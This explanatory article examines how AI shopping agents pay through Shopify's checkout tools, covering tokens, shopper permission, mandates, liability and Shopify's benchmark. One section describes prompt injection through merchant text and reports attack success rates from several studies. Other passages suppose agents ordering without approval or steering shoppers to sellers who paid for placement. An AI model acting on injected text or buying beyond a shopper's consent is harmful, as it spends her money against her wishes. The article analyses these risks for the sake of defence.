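Stripe is also working on browser checkouts for agents. Six days before the release, *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) described how Stripe had used WebMCP to speed up purchases from the browser. Agents that don't use the merchant's page need a different way to pay. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and Shop Pay's handler for UCP both use tokens, but the tokens work differently.

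In ACP, the shopper chooses a payment method in the agent's app. The app then requests a token, sending the payment method, her billing address, fraud-risk information and an allowance, which limits what the token can pay for. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic commerce in production* includes these details in the tests a developer must pass before launch. The app passes the token to the merchant, which charges it through its usual payment provider, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*.

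If Ana bought her shoes this way, the token would work only at the shoe shop and for no more than $84. But the agent's app has to pass on her payment method to get the token, whereas an agent using a saved Shop Pay card never needs her payment method.

Accepting these tokens also takes more work from merchants, because they or their technology provider must build the connections that receive orders from agents. Stripe sells a product that does much of this work. Gharib estimates in *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* that a merchant without it could need up to six months for each new agent, though Stripe has an obvious interest in a high estimate. Shopify spares its merchants most of this work by advertising Shop Pay to agents on their behalf.

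The Shop Pay handler gives a server-based agent two ways to pay. The first suits an app that displays its own checkout. The app shows Ana a Shop Pay component, she confirms the purchase in her wallet, and the app receives a single-use token for that purchase, which expires if it isn't used in time. Before the merchant charges the token, Shop Pay compares the checkout with what Ana confirmed, including the currency, destination, total and payment method. If her discount expired and the total rose from $84 to $92, Shop Pay would refuse the payment.

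In the second way, Ana links her Shop account to the agent's platform once. The platform can then see her saved payment methods and pay by sending a reference, much as the browser agent does. The access works for multiple purchases, but only for Ana and only on that platform, and it has to be renewed.

A linked payment method may also come with a budget. In Shopify's example, the monthly limit is $802.72, of which $401.36 remains. An agent with that budget could buy Ana's $84 shoes without asking her again, whereas the browser tools require her agreement before each order.

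The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who holds the card details | What the agent's side uses to pay | What limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved Shop Pay card in the browser | Shopify | A reference to the card | The shopper's session and the checkout open in the tab |
| ACP payment token | The payment provider | A token that the app passes to the merchant | The merchant and the amount allowed |
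| Shop Pay token for one purchase | Shopify | A token that works once | The purchase the shopper confirmed, and an expiry time |
| Linked Shop Pay account | Shopify | A reference and temporary access to the wallet | The shopper, the platform and any budget |

For a single purchase, the one-time Shop Pay token gives the clearest protection, because Shopify checks the total against what the shopper approved. The linked account is more convenient for repeat purchases but requires more trust in the platform.

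Shop Pay may also become unavailable partway through a purchase, because whether a store can accept it depends on factors such as the shopper's country, the currency and the items. If Ana changes her delivery address, the agent has to check the latest checkout, not just the store's public profile, to make sure Shop Pay is still available.

Not every agent is allowed to use Shop Pay, even at a store that offers it. The store in Amadon's report offered Shop Pay, but Shopify's system blocked the agent from completing the order.

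### What Shopify earns from the payment

Merchants pay Shopify a processing fee on orders that go through Shopify Payments. At an example rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, Ana's $84 order would cost the shoe shop $2.74. Part of that would go to the bank that issued her card, the card network and other companies involved in the payment.

Based on the figures Rijo reports, Shopify's revenue was about three cents for each dollar of sales in the third quarter of 2026. This ratio is a poor guide to what Shopify earns from a single payment, because it includes subscriptions, which merchants pay even if they sell nothing, and sales for which another company processed the payment.

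Shopify can earn a processing fee without Shop Pay. If Muse enters a virtual card number at the checkout of a store that uses Shopify Payments, the payment still goes through Shopify's service. So Shopify's main financial benefit from a Shop Pay partnership may come from extra sales, and from shoppers getting used to a wallet that Shopify can also offer outside its own stores.

It is less clear what agent companies receive. Albu reported that Shopify and Meta did not disclose the financial terms of their Muse partnership. Meta might receive a share of each sale, pay Shopify for access or do neither. Shopify offers other developers the chance to earn commission through Shop MCP, but its introduction to the service doesn't list the rate or who pays it. Without those terms, a merchant can't tell whether an agent's company earns more for sending shoppers to one store than to another.

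## Who gives permission, and what can go wrong

Shopify requires the shopper's agreement before an agent places an order, but it relies on the agent to ask for it. McSaveney quotes Shopify's developer documentation, which requires agents to "show the buyer the current order and total, and get their permission" first. The 2025 robots.txt notice had also required a final review but did not specify who should do it.

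### Who asks the shopper

The checkout page could prompt Ana directly. When her agent called `complete_checkout`, the page would display the $84 total and wait for her to press a button. Her answer would go straight to Shopify, so an agent that had misunderstood her could not charge her card.

Shopify's documentation describes a different arrangement. According to its list of tools, the tool places the order "after the buyer confirms it", but the list doesn't mention a prompt from the page. The page sometimes stops for the shopper, for example to sign in to Shop Pay, complete a payment challenge or go through a review step, but Shopify doesn't suggest that every order includes one of these steps. The call that ended Ana's purchase didn't contain a record of her answer either. In an ordinary purchase, then, the checkout seems to rely on the agent to call the tool only if the shopper has said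 yes.

The tools don't appear to label the shopper's final agreement to pay, though they can label other things that a merchant needs from her.

A site that uses WebMCP can request a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as a purchase (Chrome for Developers, 2026). But the dialog helps only if the agent can't answer it. An agent that can click on the page may be able to press the dialog's button, but it would have much more trouble with a fingerprint check on the shopper's phone. Link, Stripe's wallet, requires biometric approval for each purchase an agent makes and doesn't accept a password instead.

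Shopify's choice is defensible because a shopper who is talking to her agent may not be looking at the checkout tab, and a second prompt would make her approve the same order twice. But careful and careless agents make the same call, so neither Shopify nor the merchant can tell whether an agent properly asked the shopper for permission.

### Four ways permission can fail

Suppose a shopper tells her agent to "buy the cheapest brass lamp under $50" and goes to bed. The agent finds one for $46, but delivery brings the total to $54. She may have meant the limit to cover the lamp alone or the whole order. Even if the total were $49, placing the order would break Shopify's rule, because she hasn't seen it. The agent should prepare the checkout and wait for her to review it in the morning.

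If the agent went ahead anyway, any prompt that she had to answer live would stop it. A $50 spending limit would stop the $54 order, but it wouldn't stop an agent from paying $49 for a lamp that another shop sold for $30.

Other services do accept permission in advance. With agentic checkout in Google Pay, a shopper picks a product and the price she is willing to pay. Google shows her an estimated total with shipping and taxes. Before buying, the agent confirms that the price matches the amount she authorised. The agent has little to decide, since she has already chosen the product.

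Shopify has looser permission rules for personal agents connected to a Shop account. *Using Shop with personal AI agents* explains that such an agent normally prepares the checkout and leaves the shopper to pay. She can instead let it pay within a weekly, monthly or total budget without approving each purchase herself, and she can withdraw that permission at any time. The budget limits how much the agent spends, but not what it buys or which card it uses. The agent tries the card she used last, then her other saved cards if that one fails.

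A total can also change after the shopper has agreed to it. Suppose Ana approves $84 just before midnight, then her discount code expires and the total becomes $92. An agent that relies on its earlier reading of the checkout would charge her $8 more than she accepted. Calling `get_checkout` again just before paying would catch nearly every such change. To catch a change in the last second, the payment system has to compare the amount she approved with the amount it is about to charge, as Shop Pay does with its single-use tokens on the server.

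Checking the total doesn't help if the agent misreads Ana's answer. She might reply, "Yes, if they'll be here by Friday," when the shoes won't arrive until Monday. An agent that picks up only the "yes" will order the right shoes at the right price without her permission. A button marked "Pay $84" or a fingerprint check that showed the order would prevent this, because a language model wouldn't have to interpret her reply.

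The hardest case is a shopper who approves a purchase without checking it. If the shoes are going to Ana's old flat and she presses the button anyway, every check that depends on her answer will pass. If the merchant demands an extra review through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), she can skim that page as well. A budget would at least cap the cost. UCP requires merchants to send a confirmation email, which gives her another chance to notice the address, perhaps before the parcel leaves. The agent could also point out anything unusual when it asks for her approval, such as an address she hasn't used for a year.

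### UCP's trusted interface and signed mandates

UCP's January 2026 version comes close to requiring the "Pay $84" button. An agent may add items or choose an address, but unless the systems involved support signed mandates, it must then hand the checkout to a "trusted and deterministic UI", where the shopper reviews the details and places the order herself.

"Deterministic" means that ordinary code produces the screen, so the same checkout always gives the same screen. The code copies the total from the checkout object, whereas a language model summarising the order in a chat might leave out the delivery charge or give an old total.

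The rule was unchanged in the July 2026 draft of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). Shopify describes Checkout WebMCP as an implementation of UCP's checkout capability, and the page in Ana's tab is a deterministic display. But under the rule McSaveney quotes, her agent could place the order after she agreed in the chat, even if she never looked at that page. Shopify's rule for browser agents is looser than UCP's, unless a developer chooses to build a proper button. UCP's rule seems to me a better default for everyone, since it only requires the shopper to press a button once.

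A mandate is a signed record of what the shopper has allowed. Software creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. UCP uses mandates from the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025. At launch, AP2 had one kind of mandate for a particular cart and another for instructions an agent would carry out later.

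For Ana's shoes, the mandate would name the shop, the items and the $84 total. If the total rose to $92, the merchant could see that it no longer matched the mandate and refuse the order. Before going to bed, the shopper who wanted a lamp could sign her limits, including whether the $50 covered delivery.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a dispute that such a record could settle. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. These records may all be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The user may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and that access still works at the checkout.

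Under Luitel's proposal, the provider turns the request into specific limits, such as "no purchase", and the user approves them. The provider then signs the record. Every request includes a reference number for the task, and the retailer checks the limits before accepting an order. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

A provider's signature proves that the provider issued the record, but if its agent misread Ana's answer, the provider could sign a valid record of something she never agreed to. A signature that her own phone makes after a fingerprint check is better evidence that she agreed, though no signature can show that she read what she was signing.

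AP2 provides some of what Luitel asks for, but it doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or who bears the loss. Shopify's descriptions of its browser tools don't mention mandates.

### Text that an agent mistakes for an instruction

A shopper can give clear permission and still get the wrong result if someone else has misled her agent. Prompt injection is text on a page or in a tool's output that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both the shopper's request and the material it is reading as text, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest.

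Instructions in a store's text can still mislead an agent that uses Shopify's tools. A tool's reply may label a passage as a product description, but the merchant still wrote it. Reviews and messages from a merchant's apps can contain text from other people. Shopify therefore tells developers to treat merchant and third-party text in tool replies as data, not instructions. If a lamp's description contains a sentence addressed to AI agents, the agent can mention it to the shopper but shouldn't act on it. Developers can train and test a model to behave this way, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

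The checkout tools limit the damage a misled agent can do. It can't use them to swap Ana's shoes for something else or enter a new card, but it could still change the delivery address. That is a good reason to show her the address along with the total when asking for her approval.

The shopper's approval also protects her less if the misled agent writes the summary she reads. Chrome's confirmation dialog and UCP's trusted interface help if the details they show come directly from the checkout.

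### How often attacks on agents have worked

Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios before a limited release in August 2025. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new protections and 11.2 percent with them. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved protections, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The attacker in the November test could adapt its attempts, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

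WASP, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta, tested agents on working copies of websites in a closed environment. Depending on the model and setup, agents started to follow an attacker's instructions in 16 to 86 percent of cases, but completed the attacker's goal in no more than 17 percent. This was partly because the agents were not capable enough to finish the attack, and that protection will not last as agents improve.

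Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, is a simulated market in which customers' agents chose between businesses and paid them, while some businesses tried to manipulate the choice. When these businesses used prompt injection, agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent them all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at manipulation.

None of these experiments tested Shopify's checkout, and developers have since replaced the models. The results are therefore less useful for estimating how often agents go wrong today than for showing that the choice of model and protections matters. Even a low error rate could affect many people if agents made millions of purchases.

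### Who pays for an unwanted order

The merchant is the legal seller, so a shopper who doesn't want what her agent bought would normally first ask the merchant for a refund. If the merchant refuses, her options depend on where she lives, how she paid and what went wrong.

Shopify's terms for personal agents connected to Shop put most of the risk on the shopper. She is responsible for purchases made with the permission she gave, and Shopify warns that disputing one "might be unsuccessful". The agent also accepts the store's return and cancellation policies for her, so Shopify suggests telling the agent not to buy from stores that don't take returns. These terms don't cover browser agents that aren't connected to Shop, and they can't remove her legal rights.

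Under the US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If an agent ignores its instructions, the parties could dispute whether its action is attributable to the shopper. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets people avoid the effect of some mistakes they make when dealing with a seller's automated system, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent.

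Payment law asks whether the charge was unauthorised:

| Payment | What counts as unauthorised | The shopper's loss |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card, under Regulation Z | Use by another person without actual, implied or apparent authority, and without benefit to the cardholder | At most $50 |
| US debit card, under Regulation E | A transfer by another person without actual authority, and without benefit to the consumer | Usually up to $50 after a prompt report, but more after a late one |
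| EU payment, under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) | A payment to which the payer did not consent | Usually up to €50 for a lost or stolen card, but possibly all of it after gross negligence |

None of these rules mentions AI agents. The US definitions refer to another "person", which fits a thief much better than a program the shopper chose to use. If a thief takes over the shopper's agent, she has a strong claim. If the agent misinterprets her instructions, a credit card company could argue that she gave it apparent authority by letting it use her account. Regulation E doesn't mention apparent authority, but it generally excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access. A bank could try to apply that exclusion to an agent.

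European shoppers are better protected. Under PSD2, a bank has to show that the customer authenticated a disputed payment, and a record that someone used her card isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. But a shopper who completed a bank check that displayed the shop and the amount will find it hard to argue that she didn't consent.

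EU consumers also have a simpler remedy. The Consumer Rights Directive gives them 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, so they don't have to prove that an agent made a mistake. If Ana lived in Germany and had paid €84 for her shoes, including €12 for express delivery when standard delivery cost €6, she would get back €78. The shop could keep the extra €6, and she would usually pay the return postage. The right has exceptions, such as goods made to order. The United States has no equivalent federal right for online purchases in general, so an American shopper often depends on the store's policy.

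The same directive requires the seller to make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay when she places the order. If she orders by pressing a button, its label must make that obligation clear, or the contract doesn't bind her. The directive doesn't specify whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for her by calling a tool. So a merchant selling to EU consumers has a legal reason to get the acknowledgement directly from the consumer on the checkout page.

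Under the card networks' dispute process, a shopper complains to the bank that issued her card, which can reverse the charge through the network. The merchant can send evidence to contest the reversal. Networks such as Visa have categories for fraud, processing errors, and goods that never arrived or didn't match their description. An order that an agent placed by mistake fits none of these well, because nobody stole the card and the shop sent what the agent ordered.

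If the bank treats the purchase as fraud, the merchant may still lose the payment, the goods and a dispute fee, although a successful 3D Secure check usually moves the cost of fraud to the issuing bank. The merchant could point out that the parcel went to Ana's home and that she was signed in to Shop Pay, but neither fact shows that she approved this order. The evidence that would settle the matter is probably in her conversation with the agent, which the merchant can't see.

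Lawmakers have begun to address the missing evidence. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had given an agent authority. But Luitel notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the records of the agent's provider, the retailer and the payment service. NIST's draft plan from February starts with agents inside organisations. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopper's agent visiting a store, for possible later work.

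## What Shopify's test of the tools shows

Shopify published a test with the launch that compared the checkout tools with browser automation. It made 60 attempts with each method in its own test shops:

| | Checkout tools | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Cost | 58 percent lower | |
| Successful attempts | 60 | 56 |

Shopify's Checkout team ran the test, according to Weiss's *Why WebMCP matters* (2026). Gil Greenberg, Shopify's staff product manager for checkout (PYMNTS, *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents*, 2026), shared the figures. The figures therefore come from people with a stake in the result. McSaveney calls this Shopify "marking its own homework", but finds the direction of the result believable.

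Shopify's engineering article of 1 December sums up the test in one sentence and a chart, and links to an article by Greenberg on X. The sentence and chart leave out which model the agent used, what it had to buy, what the team timed and how the four attempts failed.

These details could change the size of the speedup. Suppose 27.4 seconds is the average of all 60 attempts, and each of the four failures ran for two minutes before the team stopped it. The failures would account for 480 of automation's 1,644 seconds, and the 56 successful purchases would have averaged about 21 seconds. For successful purchases, the tools would then be about twice as fast as automation, instead of the 2.7 times that Shopify reports.

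Some failures are also worse than others. A shopper could lose her shoes if the agent sends them to the wrong address, whereas an agent that gets stuck and asks for help delays her by a minute.

### Where the saving comes from

Suppose Ana wants her running shoes sent to her brother, so her agent has to change the name, street, city, state and postcode. For each field, a simple browser agent reads the page and calls the model once to click and again to type, so five fields take ten page readings and ten model calls. Closing a list of suggested addresses and checking the new total each add another reading and another call.

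With `update_checkout`, the agent calls the model once to write the new address and once to interpret the reply, and it doesn't need to read the page.

But browser automation can also fill in several fields in one step. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) lists a form-filling tool among those in Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a set of tools for operating a browser. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that can carry out actions in bulk. An agent like this could read the page, fill in all five fields, and read the page again to check the result.

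| Method | Page readings | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Browser automation, one field at a time | 12 | 12 |
| Browser automation, whole form at once | 2 | 2 |
| `update_checkout` | 0 | 2 |

The tool uses no fewer model calls on this task than the faster kind of automation. It can still save money because the model processes a checkout object instead of a whole page.

The comparison also depends on what the agent reads. For *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, a comparison of four ways for agents to use online shops, researchers in Mannheim gave their clicking agent only the accessibility tree, because adding screenshots had made it perform worse in earlier experiments. If Shopify's automated agent relied on screenshots, using the accessibility tree instead might have narrowed the gap.

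The timings suggest that Shopify didn't compare its tools with the slowest kind of automation. A simple purchase with the tools needs about four model calls, one each to read, update and complete the checkout and one to report the result. If every call took the same time, Shopify's automated agent could have made about 11 calls in its 27.4 seconds. The field-by-field agent needs more than that for the address alone, so Shopify's agent probably filled in several fields at once or had little to fill in. This estimate is rough because it ignores time spent waiting for the shop's servers.

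### Whether the four failures could be chance

The 60 attempts give only an estimate of how often each method would succeed in the long run. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 84 to 97 percent for automation and about 94 to 100 percent for the tools. (Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated experiments.) An agent that fails one purchase in 20 still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 60 in a row, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures.

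Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. It starts by assuming that the method made no difference and that four of the 120 attempts would have failed anyway. The chance that all four would happen to be automation attempts is:

60/120 × 59/119 × 58/118 × 57/117 ≈ 0.059

The chance that all four would be tool attempts is the same, so the probability of a split this uneven in either direction is about 0.12. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this probability is below 0.05, so the gap in success could be due to chance.

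The two methods may still differ in reliability, since the results are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from nothing to about 16 percentage points. A gap of 16 points would matter a great deal to someone whose agent shops every week. A somewhat larger test could have given a clearer answer. At the same rates, 90 attempts with each method would have produced six failures with one and none with the other. If the methods were equally reliable, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 0.03.

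The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. If the team repeated six purchases ten times each, one awkward menu might have caused all four failures. In that case, the true uncertainty would be greater than the intervals show.

The difference in speed is much less likely to be due to chance. Every attempt contributes a time, whereas Fisher's test uses only the number of successes and failures. For a 17-second difference between two averages of 60 attempts to be of borderline statistical significance, the times would need a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of about 47 seconds. With averages of 10 and 27 seconds, that much spread is unlikely unless a few attempts took several minutes.

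The tools were probably faster in these test shops, with this model and this kind of automation. A statistical test can't show whether they would also be faster with another agent in a real shop.

### What the test leaves out

Much can go wrong in a purchase before checkout. In *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, Hunt (2026) found that agents could build a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. If Ana needs her shoes by Friday, a ten-second checkout doesn't help her agent find out whether they will arrive in time.

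Real shops also have newsletter pop-ups, spin-to-win wheels and age checks that a test shop may lack, and McSaveney warns that these can leave an agent stuck.

The difference in speed is less noticeable once the shopper's own time is included. If Ana takes a minute to read and approve the order, the whole checkout takes about 70 seconds with the tools and 87 with automation, so the tools save her about a fifth of the time. Those 17 seconds matter most when she is watching, and she may not notice them if the agent is working in the background. Weiss found the early demonstrations of clicking agents slow and clumsy to watch, but Shopify's three measures don't include whether shoppers were happier with the tools.

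Unusual checkouts could reverse the result for reliability. Suppose one in ten of a shopper's purchases ends at a checkout without tools. An agent that follows Shopify's rules has to hand those purchases back to her, so it can complete at most 90 percent by itself. Automation can try those checkouts too, and it completed 93 percent of purchases in the test shops, though it would probably do worse at unusual checkouts.

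The tools are also hard to test with the agents people use. Weiss explains that developers can test with a bare model, but not with a representative agent that includes its maker's software, standing instructions and security checks. Those checks take time, and some may stop a purchase that a bare model would complete. Merchants therefore can't easily tell how closely Shopify's figures match what their own customers would experience.

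### Other studies of tools and clicking

Research on other websites supports the idea that good tools save work, but it also shows that adding tools can make an agent less efficient.

*WALT* (2025) presents a system that explores a website and turns the site's functions into tools. For example, it could turn a shop's search page into a single search tool. The system achieved state-of-the-art results on two research benchmarks and needed fewer model calls. But it had to explore each site first, and changing layouts or tests for human visitors could hinder it. With WebMCP, the site's developers supply the tools, so the agent doesn't have to explore the site to create them.

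*The Tool Illusion* (2026) reports less favourable results. It compared three systems, including WALT, with and without tools on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. Adding tools generally increased the number of tokens used, the pieces of text that a model processes and developers pay for. With tools, WALT needed fewer steps, a second system needed about the same number, and a third needed more.

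The researchers blame large tool libraries and unhelpful tools that language models had written. An agent has to read the descriptions of its tools and choose between them, so even unused tools add to its token use. The third system, whose token use rose most, had an extremely large library, while WALT had only a few fairly simple tools for each site. Shopify's checkout launched with three tools, all for the purchase in progress, so it is more like WALT. The finding matters more for sites that plan to register dozens of tools.

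A 2025 paper confusingly titled *webMCP* tests a different method from the proposed standard. It adds structured information to a page so that a model has less to read. The paper compares this with conventional ways of automating a page:

| Task | Tokens before | Tokens after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 3,228 | 692 | 4.3 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Logging in | 1,390 | 646 | 3.4 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
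| Changing content | 2,318 | 676 | 4.3 seconds | 4.2 seconds |

The average cost of a test fell by 53 percent, from 1.1 cents to about half a cent. The quality score fell from 98.8 to 97.9 percent. Giving the model less to read saved little time, and logging in took longer.

The experiment used 1,890 model calls and cost $18.87, or about a cent per call. Each test therefore probably needed only one call, whichever method it used. If so, the paper's results help explain Shopify's. Shorter inputs make each call cheaper, but a large gain in speed probably requires fewer calls. The paper tests its own method, so its results aren't independent evidence of how well that method works.

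None of these studies tested Shopify's tools. They make its result more plausible without confirming the size of the gain.

### Small models or better clicking

In its engineering article, Shopify argues that tools would let shoppers use simpler models, and compares using a frontier model to browse the web to mowing a lawn with a jet engine.

Shopify's argument is plausible for the mechanical part of a purchase. When Ana asks for express delivery, the model only has to pick one of two labelled options and copy its ID. Researchers could test the argument by comparing a small model using the tools with a large one using automation. Shopify's reported figures don't show whether it ran this comparison.

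The tools help less with judging what to buy. In Microsoft's simulated market, smaller models were among those that failed badly against prompt injection, so a small, cheap model might fill in the checkout correctly and still buy something the shopper didn't want.

The opposing view is that better models will make clicking good enough. Clicking already succeeded in 56 of Shopify's 60 attempts, and a better model might have avoided the other four failures. Clicking also works on sites that don't support WebMCP, so a company that wants its agent to shop everywhere has to make it good at clicking anyway, and may then see little reason to support a second method.

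Better models would also help agents that use the tools, so those agents could keep their advantage. But the tools would save less money as models became cheaper. If an automated checkout costs five cents, a 58 percent saving is 2.9 cents. If the price of using a model falls by 90 percent, the saving is about 0.3 cents. No shopper would notice that, though a company whose agents make millions of purchases might.

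Shopify can justify building tools for a saving this small because the same tools serve all its merchants. A retailer with a single website has to pay its own engineers to build and maintain them, and might reasonably wait to see how good agents become at clicking through ordinary web pages.

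## October to December 2026: additions, limits and sites that turn agents away

In the two months after the launch, Shopify extended its tools to more checkouts and opened server purchases to many more developers. But few shoppers had an agent that could use the tools, and some stores that wanted orders from agents were still blocking the agents by accident.

### New browser tools

| Addition | When it appeared | What an agent can do with it |
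|---|---|---|
| `navigate_to_storefront` | By 24 October | Leave the checkout and return to the store |
| `navigate_checkout` | Between mid-October and late November | Move between the pages of a three-page checkout |
| `create_cart` | Between 24 October and late November | Fill an empty cart |
| `ask_business` | Between 24 October and late November | Ask about the store's policies and services |
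| `get_ucp_profile` | Between 24 October and late November | Find out how to deal with the store through UCP |

The addition of `navigate_checkout` probably made the most difference. On 16 October, McSaveney reported that three-page checkouts still had no tools unless the shopper used Shop Pay. With `navigate_checkout`, an agent on an eligible three-page checkout can now enter Ana's address on the first page, choose express delivery on the second, and continue to the payment page. If she then notices a mistake in the address, the agent can go back to the first page.

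`create_cart` adds items only if the cart is empty. If Ana has already put socks in hers, the tool returns the cart's contents instead of adding the shoes, so the agent learns about the socks before it changes anything. The rule that `update_cart` replaces the whole cart may also date from this period. In October, Shopify described that tool as adding, changing or removing items, and as offering a choice when a request was ambiguous. By late November, the agent had to send the exact list of items the cart should contain.

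`ask_business` replaced the storefront's old policies tool. If the store has its own service for answering agents' questions, the tool passes the question to that service. Otherwise it searches the store's published policies and FAQ pages, according to Shopify's current list of tools. This could help with the questions about delivery and cancellation that agents failed to answer in Hunt's test of 122 stores, but only where the merchant has supplied the answers.

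An agent in Ana's tab can use `get_ucp_profile` to find the store's address for server requests. It could then continue the purchase from a server after she closes her laptop, if it has the access Shopify requires for this.

In October, Shopify also added UCP support to its permalinks, links that open a store's cart or checkout with the chosen items already in it. A permalink gives an agent less control than the server tools but takes less work to build. Each link works for only one store, so an agent buying from two stores needs two links.

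In late November, there were still no tools for business-to-business, embedded or in-app checkouts, or for the less common kinds that Shopify excludes, such as draft orders. The business-to-business exclusion may matter most, because a café that orders the same coffee every two weeks has more use for an agent than someone buying one lamp.

### Shop MCP

Shop MCP, Shopify's server for agents that shop across many merchants, began as a search service that found products and returned links for buying them on Shop's website (Shopify, *Shop MCP*). On 13 October, Shopify released a version that could also handle the purchase. It had 17 tools and a catalogue of more than a billion products, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents*.

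A developer can connect an agent to it without an API key, the code that normally identifies a developer's software. The agent searches the catalogue, builds a cart and creates one checkout for each merchant. If the shopper has signed in to Shop, the agent can also place the order once she approves it, and later look up the order to tell her where the parcel is.

This removed much of what had stopped CartAI and Gratos. Radar Digital reports that developers no longer need an individual agreement with Shopify. But a service that wants to recognise customers only through its own accounts still has to use UCP directly, and it still needs Shopify's permission to complete a checkout. Developers can avoid that requirement only by using Shopify's accounts and wallet. A gifting service may not want to ask every customer to sign in to Shop, which would help explain why developers kept requesting permission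 to complete checkouts through UCP directly after 13 October.

Shopify said it made the change because shoppers often gave up when its earlier service sent them to a merchant's website to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Walmart, by contrast, had reported that ChatGPT shoppers were more likely to buy if they went to Walmart's website. Both claims can be true, because Shop MCP can use a saved address and card, while Walmart was comparing its full website with a checkout that took one item.

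Shop MCP also works at stores that don't use Shopify. The shopper approves the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives the details of a single-use card to enter at the retailer's own checkout. This means the agent handles a card number, which Shopify's browser tools avoid, but the number is of little use to a thief after the purchase. The checkout may also have no tools for agents, and the retailer may not want agents to use it.

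At launch, the service had no webhooks, which are messages a server sends automatically when something changes. If Ana leaves the chat to pay on the merchant's page, the agent has to keep calling `get_checkout` to find out whether she has finished.

A further concern is that the platform decides which products the agent sees. In *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Manic (2026) points out that Walmart selects the products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Shop MCP gives Shopify a similar position with far more merchants. Developers can sort or filter the results, but they have to use Shopify's separate catalogue tools to replace its ranking.

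Paid placements could also influence the ranking. Shopify was testing them in its catalogue that autumn. According to EconoTimes, the company had suggested in June that they could eventually earn revenue for developers. A developer would then have a financial reason to build an agent that, when asked for the best lamp under $70, favours one whose seller had paid. The shopper could approve the exact total without knowing why the agent picked that lamp.

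### What it takes to keep the tools working

On 1 December, Yoav Weiss published Shopify's engineering account of the release to share the company's experience with other web developers and propose changes. Shopify's instructions to agent developers show some of the practical difficulties.

Many of the limits come from the page changing while the agent works, which can make the agent lose a tool's reply. This matters more now that two of the checkout tools exist only to change the page. Every developer has to write code to recover from lost replies.

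Chrome's developers planned to start phasing out text inputs in version 155. Because people update their browsers at different times, an agent needs to handle both input formats for a while.

Shopify's own changes can break agents too. In late November, an agent with the name `search_shop_policies_and_faqs` written into its code would no longer find that tool, but one that reads the current list and picks a tool by its description would find `ask_business` and keep working. Letting a model choose the tool has that advantage, but a badly worded description could send many agents to the wrong tool at once.

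### Which shoppers can use the tools

The tools need both a Chromium-based browser and an agent that supports WebMCP. The browser requirement is easier to meet. In New Zealand in September, Chrome had 56.8 percent of browsing, Edge 9.3, Samsung Internet 3.2 and Opera 1.2, according to StatCounter figures cited by McSaveney. These browsers all have Chromium versions and together account for about 70 percent, but the true Chromium share is lower because Chrome on an iPhone normally runs on Apple's browser engine. Microsoft's trial of WebMCP in Edge was also due to end in November.

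Access to suitable agents was limited in mid-October. Google had announced auto browse only for the United States and India, Meta had launched Muse in the United States, and ChatGPT could call a page's tools only with certain models.

A New Zealand merchant could therefore have the tools on every page but hardly any customers with an agent to call them. McSaveney sees this as giving local retailers a few months to form a view.

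### When a willing store blocks an agent

Walmart is one of Muse's partners and wants orders from agents, but in early October its website was stopping them at a button that asks visitors to verify they are human. A Walmart spokesperson told TechCrunch that the blocks weren't intentional, according to McSaveney.

Retailers use such buttons against programs that copy their prices, test stolen cards or buy up scarce products. The software behind the button typically judges a visit by clues such as whether it comes from a home connection or a data centre, whether the browser has visited before, and how the pointer moves. Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so its visits come from a data centre, which counts against it. An agent in Ana's own Chrome uses her connection and has her history with the store, so it should meet the button less often.

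WebMCP can't solve this problem, because the store's tools are on the page that the agent hasn't reached. The agent might manage to press the button, but the button is there to keep software out, so a well-behaved agent would ask the shopper to press it. That takes a moment if she is watching, but if she has left Muse to shop while she is at work, the purchase has to wait until she responds.

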